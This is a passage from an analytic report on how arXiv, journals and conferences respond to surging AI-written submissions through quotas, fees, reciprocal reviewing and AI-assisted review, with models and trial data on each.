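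Wikipedia could test whether the wider ban has done better by mixing random samples of removed pages and of new pages that stayed up, then asking volunteers to check every citation without knowing which pages had been removed. This would give the rates of both wrongful removals and misses. Deletion counts can't replace this test, because they rise both when more AI text arrives and when editors catch more of it. Checking 100 pages at 80 minutes each would take about 130 hours from volunteers who are already short of time.

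## Limiting how much each person may submit

A *submission quota* is a fixed limit on how many claims one person may submit in a period. Enforcing it only requires counting submissions, whereas Stack Overflow and Wikipedia must work out whether AI wrote a text before they can apply their bans on AI-written text. On a small scale, curl limits each contributor to two open code proposals. In 2026 several journals, a large conference and arXiv introduced quotas for papers.

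### Four new rules at arXiv

Volunteer moderators at arXiv check that each paper fits its category and meets basic scholarly standards before it goes online. Within a single year, arXiv adopted four rules to protect the moderators' time.

Since October 2025, arXiv has posted computer science position papers, which argue for an opinion, and surveys of earlier work only after a journal or conference has reviewed and accepted them. Officially arXiv had never accepted either kind of paper, but moderators had let some in at their discretion. According to The Decoder, moderators faced a surge of surveys that AI had probably written and that offered little insight. The rule saves moderators work by relying on peer reviewers, who are also short of time.

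In January 2026 arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author. Previously, an academic email address was enough. Gault (2026) describes the change as part of arXiv's long struggle with AI spam.

In May arXiv announced that it would ban authors for a year if they submitted AI output they had not checked. According to TechSpot, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents. Moderators need "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist or a note from the AI telling the author to fill in the real numbers, according to CERN Courier (2026). Like Wikipedia's first rule on speedy deletion, the ban relies on signs of carelessness that a moderator can confirm quickly. In a post quoted by Economist Writing Every Day, arXiv's scientific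 director, Steinn Sigurðsson, said the aim was largely to stop newcomers and bad actors from "trying repeatedly". Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. Authors who remove the obvious traces will also escape it.

Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has let each person submit at most two papers per calendar month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explains that people used to have a practical limit on how many papers they could produce, and moderators restricted the few who went well above it. With AI, nobody knows where that limit is. arXiv calls the cap a "stopgap" while it improves its moderation tools and decides what to expect of authors who use AI.

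Monthly submissions to arXiv about doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then almost doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Over the last two years, submissions to the AI category grew more than sixfold while other categories roughly doubled, according to 闻乐 (2026). arXiv complained of thin papers, dense AI-written papers and "salami papers", which divide one study into several. Dietterich said in a statement that a fairly small share of authors took up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, so other people's papers could wait for days or weeks.

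闻乐 also describes a demonstration in which Raphael Wimmer, a human-computer interaction researcher, used an AI tool to write up an experiment he had never done. The write-up took 54 seconds. At that speed, a person could use up a month's quota in under two minutes.

The quota applies across all of arXiv's categories combined. A paper counts only against the person who submits it, so co-authors keep their own two slots. A rejected paper still uses up a slot, because moderators have spent time on it, but a paper doesn't count if the submitter deletes it before arXiv announces it. Submitters may therefore be able to save a slot by deleting a paper after moderators have begun to question it. Since 2024, arXiv has also had a separate limit of three submissions in progress at once.

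### Why October's record settles little

arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September. Both months had 22 weekdays, so the calendar explains little of the increase.

Judging the cap requires an estimate of how many papers would have arrived without it. At the average growth rate of the previous two years, October would have brought about 41,500, slightly fewer than it did. But that is a poor forecast for a single month, because growth may have sped up and conference deadlines move papers from one month to the next. If 5% of September's papers were above the new limit, stopping all of them would remove about 2,000 papers a month, and a busy October could easily hide a drop of that size.

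Authors also need time to respond to the cap. Someone with five papers ready on October 1 can submit two that month, two in November and one in December, so at first the cap only delays papers. Meanwhile, people who want to get around it will learn how. But arXiv announced the cap on the day it took effect, so nobody could rush papers in beforehand.

The cap could help moderators even if total submissions rose, as long as it stopped the few authors who take up the most moderator time. arXiv could check this by comparing people who submitted three or more papers a month before the cap with everyone else, and by tracking how long ordinary papers wait.

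### How other quotas count co-authors

The *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* (JPART) received 45 to 50 papers a month in autumn 2023 and 119 in April 2026. In July 2026 it began a one-year trial of a quota, which JPART (2026) attributes largely to generative AI. From January 2027 an author may submit three papers a year, but only two if editors reject both without review. Until then, each limit is one higher. A paper counts in full toward each listed author's limit.

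*The Accounting Review* limits each author to eight first-round submissions in any 24-month period (Lawford, 2026, *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*).

For its 2027 conference, ICLR limits each author to 20 papers. Only one of those may be a paper with no author eligible to review, which usually means that none of its authors has published at a major machine-learning venue. If authors exceed either limit, the organisers reject the excess papers at random, so authors have good reason to decide for themselves which papers to submit.

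About 20% of submissions to ICLR in 2026 had no reviewer among their authors. ICLR rejected a quarter of these papers without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with authors on the programme committee, though many of the papers without a reviewer were excellent. About 40% of them came from authors who had submitted more than one such paper. The new limit of one per author would therefore have affected at most 8% of all submissions and removed fewer than that.

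*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal, had three times as many submissions as a year earlier, and many people were sending in four to six papers within a week or two. Since July its authors have had a yearly budget of 2, and each paper costs every one of its authors

1/(1 + 2^(−p) + 3^(−p) + … + a^(−p))

Here a is the number of authors. TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* set the rule so that someone who writes only nine-author papers can submit nine a year, which makes p about 0.54. A paper then takes 1 unit from a single author's budget, 0.59 from each of two authors, 0.32 from each of five and 0.22 from each of nine. Papers that editors reject without review take the same amount, and every author needs enough budget left to submit. People who review or edit for the journal get twice the budget.

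The table shows the most that five people could submit in a year, either always writing together or each writing alone. It uses the 2027 rule for JPART and assumes that all five are eligible to review for ICLR and none reviews for TMLR.

| Venue | Limit per person | How a joint paper counts | Together | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 2 a month | Against the submitter only | 120 | 120 |
| ICLR | 20 a year | In full against every author | 20 | 100 |
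| *The Accounting Review* | 8 in 24 months | Presumably in full against every author | 4 on average | 20 on average |
| JPART | 3 a year | In full against every author | 3 | 15 |
| TMLR | Budget of 2 a year | In part against every author | 6 | 10 |

Counting a paper in full against every coauthor discourages collaboration. If a professor has already joined three students' submissions to JPART this year, a fourth student has to wait until January or leave the professor off. Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, calls for a rule that avoids this. If each paper were divided equally among its authors, nine authors would each use a ninth of a slot, and a solo author with two slots could submit 18 papers by adding eight names to each.

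Shah's solution starts from surveys of how much credit people give each author. The lead author of a paper with n authors gets about 1/H of the credit, where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. If the paper also counts as 1/H of a submission toward the lead author's limit, adding names lets the lead author submit more papers but cuts the credit for each by the same factor, so the lead author gains nothing by doing it.

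TMLR uses a more generous version, and by Shah's measure its authors can gain by padding their papers with extra names. A lead author gets 2 units of credit from two solo papers, but about 3.2 from nine papers that each list the same eight extra people. However, those eight also use up their own allowances, and the nine people could have submitted 18 papers separately. Padding therefore adds to the journal's load only if the extra names belong to people who would have submitted little themselves.

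### Letting authors pick their best work

A quota may also improve the papers that arrive. In Lawford's model an author has M finished papers and K slots, cannot transfer the slots to anyone else, and uses them for the best K papers. Suppose that papers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. On average, M random values divide this range into M + 1 equal gaps, so the best paper has an expected value of M/(M + 1) and the second best (M − 1)/(M + 1). With three papers these are 0.75 and 0.5, and their mean is 0.625. In general the mean value of the submitted papers is

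1 − (K + 1)/(2(M + 1))

With two slots, the mean becomes 1 − 3/(2(M + 1)), which rises to 0.864 for an author with ten papers (M = 10). Without a quota, the author would submit everything, and the mean would be 0.5 however many papers they had.

An extra paper can never make the selection worse, because the author submits it only in place of a weaker one. This is true even if AI mostly produces bad papers. But in the model, a paper's quality doesn't depend on how many the author writes, whereas an author who writes ten may take less care over each.

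The mean also omits the value of the papers that the quota excludes. An author with three papers can submit about 83% of their papers' total value, but an author with ten can submit only about 35%. This may be worthwhile for overloaded reviewers, who have a fifth as many papers to read from the author with ten. But the quota excludes that author's third-best paper, which has an expected value of 0.73, while admitting the second-best paper from the author with three, which has an expected value of only 0.5.

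A submission fee is more flexible, since an author with an unusually good set of papers can pay to submit more of them. Lawford compares a fee and a quota that produce the same expected number of reviews. Let d be the share of an author's papers that the fee deters. The quota gives at least as high a mean value if

σ² + 2γ ≥ K(M − K)/(M²(M + 1))

where σ² is the variance of d across authors and γ is the covariance between d and the general quality of an author's work. A quota therefore does better when authors react very differently to the fee, or when the fee mostly deters the better ones.

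With ten papers and two slots, the right side is about 0.0145. If a fee makes every author hold back 80% of their papers, the mean value is 0.90, higher than the quota's 0.864. If half the authors hold back 65% and the other half 95%, with no difference in general quality, σ² is 0.0225 and the mean falls to 0.844, which is lower than the quota's. Such differences are plausible, because a fee too small to matter to a well-funded laboratory may stop a student from submitting.

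All of this depends on authors being able to rank their own papers, but they don't need to know how good each one is. Lawford cites a survey at a large computer science conference in which the typical author expected a 70% chance of acceptance, when the real rate was about 25%. This overconfidence doesn't change an author's ranking if it affects all of their papers equally. Lawford also cites a study of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, in which authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did.

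That is encouraging, but citations measure influence, and a flawed paper can be influential. Authors who benefit from acceptance will also rank their papers by chance of acceptance, which may have little to do with truth once reviewers are judging by appearances. If an argument is obfuscated, even an honest author can't find the flaw and so has no reason to hold the paper back. If rankings are random, the mean stays at 0.5, and the quota reduces the number of papers without improving them.

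Yearly quotas make authors choose most carefully which papers to submit. Under TMLR's yearly quota, a solo author who finishes four good papers has to send two elsewhere. arXiv's limit is monthly, so a paper left over from October can be submitted in November, and someone who finishes two papers a month never has to give one up.

### One person with many accounts

A quota for each person limits the load only if it is hard to pose as several people. Someone with ten papers a month can get around arXiv's limit with five accounts. Security researchers call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. Curl's team faced a simple version when reporters it had banned opened new accounts the next day.

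January's endorsement rule matters to October's cap because it makes each new arXiv account harder to get. But an account keeps providing slots after its first year. If an endorsement takes ten hours to obtain, that is 25 minutes for each of the 24 slots in the first year, and later slots take no more time. Established authors could also sell endorsements or vouch for people they don't know.

Bans shorten the life of a false account. If moderators find clear evidence against one in twenty of its papers, an account that submits two a month will last ten months on average before they suspend it. TMLR threatens lifetime bans for people who open duplicate accounts to evade the quota. That may deter academics with careers to protect, but it matters less to someone who can discard a false name. The journal also has to detect the duplicates first.

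Both arXiv and TMLR refuse to list AI systems as authors. A user who runs a thousand copies of an AI system can still submit only two papers a month to arXiv, unless the user finds more people, real or invented, to submit the rest. Quotas are therefore one of the few remedies that copying AI systems does not directly weaken.

Paper mills already have a supply of real people, namely their customers. A mill that sells one paper each to 500 researchers can stay within all of these quotas, because every paper has a different author. Avasthi (2026) also points out that a mill can rotate submitters at arXiv as easily as an honest team can.

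### Changing the submitter or the author list

Honest teams will also rotate who submits. telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger, expects large collaborations to avoid arXiv's limit by having different co-authors submit. arXiv advises co-authors to coordinate who submits. Five people who work together can post ten papers a month, so the quota hardly matters for many teams.

Rotation doesn't work at ICLR or JPART, which count every author, but a busy author can leave their name off a paper. Zhong (2026), in *Position*, suspects this is the main effect of such quotas. In 2025 the 25th most prolific author at ICLR appeared on 21 papers and the 50th on 17, so a limit of 20 would have affected only a few dozen people. Nobody was first author on more than seven, so the busiest authors were probably minor contributors to many of their papers, which could go ahead without them. Zhong admits having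 no direct evidence that authors would respond this way.

If Zhong is right, the organisers would receive nearly as many papers as before, but with less accurate author lists, some of which might omit the person best able to answer for the paper. The smaller quotas at JPART and TMLR are harder to avoid this way, because they affect lead authors, who have more to lose by removing their names.

Authors can also respond to a limit by combining papers. Someone who has split one study into three papers but may submit only two might merge all three into one longer paper. Readers would probably prefer that, but reviewers still have to check all the results, so the limit reduces their work by less than it reduces the number of papers. ICML addresses splitting more directly. Its policy is to treat all the papers an author submits that year as prior work, so an author gains less by submitting small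 variations on one idea.

### Honest authors who write a lot

Avasthi argues that arXiv's cap mostly misses the people who cause the problem and hurts others, such as a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work, a student posting thesis chapters, or anyone facing a conference deadline. A rejection also uses up half an author's monthly allowance, even if the moderator was wrong.

A laboratory can usually find a second submitter, so a submission limit mainly burdens people who work alone. At arXiv, the limit mostly causes delay. A student with four chapters needs two months to post them, which could matter if a rival is working on the same problem. Authors also have some reason to delete a doubtful paper before moderators decide, and Avasthi fears that they will hold back unusual or unfinished work that others could have used.

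Avasthi would rather target the small share of authors who submit most of the bad papers. This would be fairer, but identifying them takes moderator time that arXiv lacks. JPART's separate limit on papers that editors reject unread is a modest step in this direction, because authors whose work reaches reviewers get one more try. Venues could also raise the quota for people with a good record, but this would disadvantage newcomers.

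### More people, more papers

Even a quota that nobody evades limits only the number of papers per person. Boboris reports a sharp rise in submissions per author at archives generally, so a quota can stop part of the growth. The rest comes from new authors, and a quota on individuals will not keep them from submitting.

arXiv submissions have recently grown by about 40% a year. If a quota cut the average number of papers per person by 20% and the number of people submitting then grew at that 40% rate, the total would be back where it started after eight months. If everyone allowed to submit used both slots every month, about 20,200 people would be enough to produce September's load.

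ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) shows how quickly submissions can outgrow the supply of reviewers. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for conferences on language technology, received 10,518 papers in January and 17,087 in May. The number of qualified reviewers rose from 8,633 to 10,636, so papers per reviewer rose from 1.2 to 1.6. Some of the increase may reflect which conference deadlines were approaching.

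Lawford notes that authors who reach a quota can also take their papers to a venue without one. This reduces the load on the first venue but not on reviewers, who often work for both. *California Management Review* already had submission caps, found them insufficient, and added a fee in September 2026.

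## Charging for submissions or requiring reviews in return

Unlike a quota, a charge lets people submit as much as they like, as long as each submission is worth the charge to them. The charge can be money, computing time or work for the venue. It improves the submissions a venue receives only if people with weak claims are less willing to meet it than people with sound ones.

### Postage paid in computing time

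Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed requiring senders to spend computing time on each email. The sender's computer would solve a puzzle based on the message, the recipient and the time. Solving the puzzle might take ten seconds, and checking the answer a hundredth of a second. Solving many puzzles together must not save any work, so a thousand messages would take nearly three hours.

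One of their puzzles is to find a square root modulo a large prime, a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by the prime. For a prime of the length they suggest, the best known methods need about a thousand multiplications to find the root, and the recipient needs one to check it. Sending a message therefore takes much more computation than admitting it, but the recipient still has to read it to find out whether it is any good.

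Dwork and Naor also planned exemptions. Friends could write without solving puzzles, and approved bulk senders could instead pay a fee, which might go to the recipients.

In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton worked out how hard the puzzles would have to be. An average computer sent about 60 emails a day, not counting mailing lists. To make spam unprofitable for people who bought their own computers, the puzzles would have to limit each machine to about 2,000 messages a day, or one every 43 seconds. But spammers also hijacked other people's computers. If they controlled a million, bringing spam down to 1% of email would require puzzles that took almost six minutes, limiting each machine to 250 messages a day.

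Both limits are well above 60, but some people send far more than the average. Laurie and Clayton studied one day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Allowing for slower computers, the two limits would have stopped 0.6% and 1.6% of customers from sending all their mail. Many people also turn on a computer just before they write, and limits applied hour by hour would have delayed between 5% and 13% of them. According to CircleID, Dwork later agreed that hijacked computers made the scheme unusable.

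CircleID also describes a proposal by Camp and Liu to combine puzzles with reputations, because more than 95% of computers that suddenly start sending mail are sending spam. A journal that set its prices by reputation would charge students more than professors.

### Whom a fee deters

*California Management Review* charges $75 to $150 per article under its new policy, according to ConJunction's *Submission Fees Are Coming* (2026). Authors pay before the editors consider the paper, and the editors may still reject it without review. The journal said it introduced the fee because of AI's effect on submission numbers.

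The argument for a submission fee is that bulk submitters pay the most per accepted paper. At $150 a submission, someone who submits a hundred generated papers in the hope that one gets in pays $15,000 for that acceptance. An author whose papers each have an even chance pays an average of $300 per acceptance.

If acceptance is worth V more to an author than the next-best option, and the author expects to succeed with probability p, the fee f is worth paying when

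pV ≥ f

With V at $1,500 and a fee of $150, authors with less than a 10% chance of acceptance won't submit. This works well if everyone feels the fee equally. But a researcher whose laboratory pays may submit a hopeless paper, while a student for whom each dollar matters five times as much will submit only with a chance above 50%. The journal then loses some of the student's good papers and still receives bad ones from the laboratory. ConJunction makes this objection to the new fee, and in Lawford's comparison, such uneven reactions can also make a quota work better than a fee.

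Economics journals have long charged submission fees. For *The Price of Submission*, Fourie (2026) collected the policies of 500 economics journals in July 2026, using automated searches and some checks by hand. Of these journals, 113 (22.6%) charge for submission, with a median fee of $143. The share is 68% among the 50 highest-ranked journals and 2% among the 50 lowest. AI is probably not the main reason for these fees. Among the 66 journals that Fourie could compare with their 2019 policies, only one had introduced an ordinary fee since then and two had dropped theirs, though 23 had raised an existing fee.

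Current fees may be too low to deter many people. In an earlier paper, Fourie cites an estimate that they come to about 1% of what an acceptance is worth to an author. If a rejected paper couldn't be published elsewhere, such a fee would deter only authors with less than a 1% chance of acceptance. But a rejected paper can usually go to another journal. If the next journal offers 90% of the value, acceptance at the first adds only 10%, so the same fee deters authors whose chance at the first is below 10%.

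Waiting for a decision is also a price. Fourie considers authors whose chances of acceptance are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a journal whose reviewers can handle a share z of the papers that would arrive if everyone submitted. The journal then has to turn away everyone whose chance is below 1 − z. An author right at that limit expects to gain 1 − z of the prize, which is the extra value of acceptance there. If the wait costs such an author a share h of the prize, the fee that brings submissions down to capacity is

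1 − z − h

as a share of the prize, or zero if this is negative. With reviewers for 40% of the papers and a wait that costs 25% of the prize, the fee has to be 35%. If the journal speeds up its decisions and the wait costs only 10%, the fee has to rise to 50%. A journal that uses AI to answer authors faster may therefore attract more weak papers, unless it also charges more.

### Where the deterred papers go

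As with a quota, a paper that a fee keeps out of one journal often goes to another. An author who gives up after three rejections might plan to try journals A, B and C. If A introduced a fee, the author would try B, C and D instead. If each journal asks for three reports, reviewers may write nine reports either way, and the fee moves the paper from A's queue to D's.

The fee saves reviewers' time overall only if authors make fewer attempts or move to journals that ask for fewer reports. The possible saving depends heavily on how persistent authors are. In Fourie's model, if half the unsuccessful authors try again each time, up to five journals, a paper goes through 1.94 attempts on average. If everyone keeps trying and failing, it goes through five.

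Lower-ranked journals rarely charge, so they would get much of the extra load. Fourie has no data on where deterred papers end up. Journals could find out by tracking submissions before and after they change their fees.

Fees can also pay for more checking. If half of all submissions reach reviewers and each of those gets three reports, a $150 submission fee could pay $100 per report. This helps only if payment makes reviewers willing to review more, and payment to reviewers appears in only ten of the records in Fourie's census.

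According to *Reinforcing Research Transparency at Management Science*, the journal began charging $79 in August 2025 to support its reproducibility program, in which it works with a nonprofit certification agency. Such a fee can pay for more checking even if it deters nobody.

The fee may deter few people, because the journal waives it generously. INFORMS's *Submission Fee FAQ* lists exemptions for members of the society that publishes the journal and for authors from poorer countries. Anyone else who cannot pay can say so without giving a reason, and the editors never find out who did. This protects students, but someone who submits AI-written papers in bulk can do the same.

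### Deposits, and why curl did not charge

A refundable deposit can make weak papers more expensive to submit than strong ones. If a journal collects $100 and returns it when a paper meets a minimum standard, an author with a 90% chance of meeting it loses $10 on average, and one with a 20% chance loses $80. But both need $100 upfront, and Fourie notes that a later refund doesn't help someone who lacks the money today. Charging only for accepted papers would solve that problem but remove most of the deterrent, because authors would lose only time on a rejected paper.

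A deposit also depends on checkers judging correctly. Someone who submits an obfuscated argument would probably get the money back, while an honest author whom the checkers misunderstood might lose it.

curl (2025) considered a deposit when it was receiving mostly false vulnerability reports. Stenberg suggested to the mailing list that August that if ending the bounty didn't help enough, the team could require a contract or a deposit before it accepted a report. Later, on the blog daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg explained why the team would end the bounty but not charge. International payments are complicated to handle, and complaints and reversed payments would add work. A charge would also keep out some people who had found real problems. Stenberg did not rule out charging in the future.

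If curl had required a deposit in spring 2026 and refunded it only for confirmed reports, about five in six reporters would have lost their deposit, including many who had found a real bug. Refunding it for every real bug would have cut that share to about two in five. But curl no longer paid for reports, so even careful reporters would have risked money to do the project a favour.

### A duty to review

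Reciprocal reviewing requires people who submit papers to review papers too. Authors then supply some of the checking time that the venue is short of.

In software engineering, reviewing in return for submitting is still mostly an informal norm. Parra, Haiduc and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering*, describe the ideal as "to review as much as you are reviewed", which means three reviews for each submitted paper at a typical venue. No system tracks this balance across venues. The ASE conference more than doubled its programme committee between 2020 and 2025, from 148 people to 326, but submissions rose from 408 to 1,136, so the average member's load grew from 8.3 papers to 10.5.

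The large machine-learning conferences have made reviewing compulsory for many authors, and Zhong describes several of their rules. In May 2025 ACL Rolling Review required every eligible author to be available to review, except in circumstances such as parental leave. Authors are eligible once they have published a few papers at recognised venues. Since July 2025 those who lack the expertise have also been able to ask for an exemption, but being too busy is not usually enough. The AAAI conference told its 2026 reviewers to "do your best" with papers outside their field.

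Conferences enforce the duty to review by threatening to reject or bar reviewers' own papers. In 2025 the computer vision conference CVPR rejected 19 papers it would otherwise have accepted, because at least one author of each had abandoned their reviews or written extremely poor ones. ACL Rolling Review has experimented with barring such reviewers from submitting to its next round.

Whether a duty to review keeps up with AI depends on whether it applies to each author or to each paper. Suppose every paper needs four reviews. If each eligible author must write four, there are enough reviews when there is one paper per eligible author, but only half as many as needed if AI doubles the number of papers per author. If each paper's authors must instead write four reviews between them, the number of reviews increases with the number of papers.

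ACL Rolling Review shows the problem with setting the reviewing duty per author. As it grew between January and May 2026, each qualified reviewer's share rose from about 3.7 reviews to 4.8, at three reviews per paper.

A reviewing duty has to cover each resubmission, because a new venue will need new reviews. At four reviews per attempt and 1.94 attempts per paper, authors would owe almost eight reviews per paper. Some papers have no author who can review. If these make up a fifth of submissions, as at ICLR in 2026, the duty for each of the others rises from four reviews to five. Somebody also has to stop senior authors from passing the whole duty to their students.

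This duty also takes a fairly large amount of authors' time. Parra and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of reviewers spent more than two hours on a journal paper. At three hours per review, authors owe twelve hours of work for each submission, however quickly AI wrote the paper. Someone with ten papers owes 120 hours. A grant can pay a fee but can't simply supply these hours, although people with heavy teaching loads will find them harder to spare.

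### Reviews that people don't want to write

Authors spend those twelve hours only if they do the reviews themselves. With AI, they can produce four plausible reviews in a few minutes, and the requirement then produces enough reviews but little checking.

Compelled reviews might be poor even without AI. Zhong calls universal compulsory reviewing "a slow-acting poison". Someone who contributed one specialised part to a paper may not be able to judge a more general paper, and an author with little interest in the task will do just enough to avoid a penalty. This is plausible, but Zhong has no data comparing compelled reviews with voluntary ones. Authors who review for the conference they submitted to also have a conflict of interest, because they may gain if competing papers do badly.

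In 2026, ICML used watermarks to try to catch AI-written reviews. The watermarks flagged about 1% of reviews as AI-generated in violation of its policy, and the conference rejected about 2% of submissions over such violations. At ICLR, which allowed AI use, Pangram flagged 21% of reviews as AI-generated. ICML's ban may have discouraged many reviewers from using AI, but its watermarks probably also missed some who used it anyway. Zhong expects the watermarks to catch fewer people as more reviewers learn about them.

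Rejecting a reviewer's own paper also becomes a weaker threat as papers get easier to write. If a reviewer saves 12 hours by using AI and a lost paper would take 200 hours to replace, the threat deters them if the chance of getting caught is above 6%. If AI cuts the replacement time to 20 hours, that chance has to be above 60%. A temporary ban on new submissions loses less of its effect, because the author can't get around it by writing another paper.

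If AI-written reviews are good enough to count, the conference can generate them itself and doesn't need to require them from authors.

### Credits for reviewing well

Zhong would rather reward people who want to review. Under the August 2026 version of the proposal, reviewers would earn "OpenReview Points", named after the platform that many machine-learning conferences use, and spend them at any conference that takes part. These are Zhong's example values, which conferences would have to adjust:

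| Earning or spending | Points |
|---|---|
| Complete a normal review | +1 |
| Complete an emergency review | +2 |
| Be named an outstanding reviewer | +3 extra |
| Opt out of an assigned review duty | −5 |
| Excuse a co-author from reviewing | −10 |
| Ask for another expert reviewer | −50 |
| Register for a conference free | −100 |

If the normal duty is four reviews, someone who opts out has already done five at another time. People would therefore review when they have time.

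Authors would also deposit about ten points with each paper, and would lose them if the paper fell below the standard of a "fair attempt". Zhong cites experiments at NeurIPS in which two panels of reviewers agreed most about clearly bad papers, so the conference could identify these fairly reliably. A deposit in points doesn't exclude people who lack money, and newcomers would start with some points. But an author whose papers always pass would get every deposit back and, unless points expire, could keep submitting without doing another review. The deposit therefore discourages bad papers but doesn't guarantee enough reviewers for good ones.

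The scheme depends on fair judgments of review quality. If every completed review earned a point, people who generated reviews with AI could earn the most. Zhong would limit how many reviews each person can do for points and let fellow reviewers vote to penalise bad ones. A senior reviewer would have to confirm each penalty, and the penalised reviewer could appeal. These checks take more of reviewers' time and may not catch a well-written review that overlooks a paper's main flaw. People must also be unable to sell their points, since buying them would amount to paying a fee. The largest conferences, which rarely work together, would have to agree on what a point is worth. Zhong has not tested the scheme, and suggests beginning with rewards that conferences already give, such as free registration.

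### Asking authors to withdraw papers

Authors might also volunteer to reduce reviewers' workload. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?*, from April 2026, presents a thought experiment about cooperation in which authors can choose to enter their papers in a lottery before review. The lottery rejects some of the entered papers unread, perhaps one in ten. The venue accepts as many papers as before, but reviewers have fewer to read and so should judge them more accurately. People who submit weak papers lose little by entering, because their papers would probably be rejected anyway. The paper does not recommend the lottery as a policy.

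In the model, the error in reviewers' scores falls by the factor

w^β

where w is the share of papers left after the lottery and β measures how strongly the error depends on the load. Authors care partly about publishing and partly about the quality of what their field publishes. In one example with 50 authors who give these equal weight, 22 enter. If nine-tenths of the weight is on publishing, only seven do.

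With 22 entries, the lottery removes about two papers, or 4% of the load. If β is 8, as the main results assume, this reduces the error by about 30%. But ICLR's review scores from 2017 to 2025 suggest that β is only 0.06, in which case the error would fall by about 0.3%. That estimate of β is probably too low, because ICLR also increased the number of reviews per paper over those years, which hid some of the effect of its growth.

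Even so, the lottery needs a much stronger effect to be worthwhile at a venue like ICLR. If everyone took part and the venue accepted 10% of papers, β would have to be about 1 for the gain in accuracy to make up for the good papers lost. At acceptance rates of 20% or 32%, even a β of 20 would not be enough. At a venue that also accepted 10% of papers but had an error more than four times as large, a β of 0.12 would be enough.

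Cooperation also gets harder as a field grows, because each author has less influence on the overall result. The improvement in the quality of accepted papers roughly halves when the number of authors rises from 100 to 500, and the largest conferences now receive many thousands of papers. People who submit AI-written papers in bulk have little reason to enter the lottery. The venue still fills the same number of places, so they would face slightly less competition whenever someone else entered and lost.

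## Using AI to check

AAAI, a large AI conference, gave every paper that reached full review for its 2026 meeting one clearly labelled AI review, without scores, alongside at least two human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the system reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day for under $1 each. It could run code and search the web, and it criticised and revised its own drafts.

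Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires about individual AI and human reviews, rating them from −2 to 2 on nine criteria. The AI reviews did better on six, and their largest lead was 0.67 points, for identifying technical errors. They were rated worse on the other three, for giving more weight to minor issues, making more technical errors and offering slightly more unhelpful suggestions. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI had raised a concern a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49% that it had overlooked something a human would probably have caught. These are impressions from people who chose to respond and knew which reviews were AI-written.

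AAAI kept all its human reviewers, so the pilot saved no reviewer hours. Only 14% of committee members who answered said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

In a randomized trial at ICLR in 2025, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used AI to improve human reviews (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025). They sent reviewers private AI feedback on nearly 19,000 reviews, asking them to make vague comments specific, look again at passages they might have missed, or rephrase rude remarks. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, against 9.4% in the control group. Two researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. However, all 100 came from reviewers who had followed most of the advice.

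The trial did not measure whether reviewers caught more flaws. The AI rarely commented on misunderstandings of a paper, because its designers required it to be certain and to quote the relevant passage. Acceptance rates were 32.3% for papers with feedback and 30.8% for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### How experts rated AI criticisms

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and the rest from three AI systems that read the same manuscripts, along with any code and supplementary files. The scientists, who worked in each paper's field, judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence.

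| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI systems were wrong more often than the best human, but more of their correct criticisms were important. Only GPT-5.2's lead in the last column is too large to attribute to chance.

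Kim and colleagues let each AI make at most five criticisms per paper, and regard this as a handicap. The limit probably raised the AI's percentages, because a reviewer who may list only five points will leave out the trivial ones. The top-rated humans had no limit, and the scientists gave full marks to 544 of their criticisms, compared with 259 of GPT-5.2's. An author therefore got about twice as many useful criticisms from the best human. In a later test with the newer GPT-5.4, raising the limit from five to fifteen doubled the number of criticisms without lowering their quality, as judged by another AI.

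Together, the three AI systems commented on the parts of a paper that 83% of the human criticisms addressed, but they made only 46% of those criticisms. Of the points the AI systems raised, 26% were ones no human had raised, and about four-fifths of those were correct.

The scientists' most common complaint was that the AI didn't know what was normal in a field. For example, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis, but physicists at CERN keep such details internally and nobody expects them in the paper. The AI also often said something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of air pollution in China for ignoring a known bias in climate models, although the paper described the correction and gave its equation. An editor can catch a false claim that something is missing by checking the paper,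 but needs to know the field to tell when an objection ignores its norms.

The AI systems were better than people at tedious work, such as checking statistical assumptions and reading the submitted code. One expert was impressed that GPT-5.2 had compared a paper's equations with its code, and admitted to not doing this regularly because it takes so long.

### How many known errors AI finds

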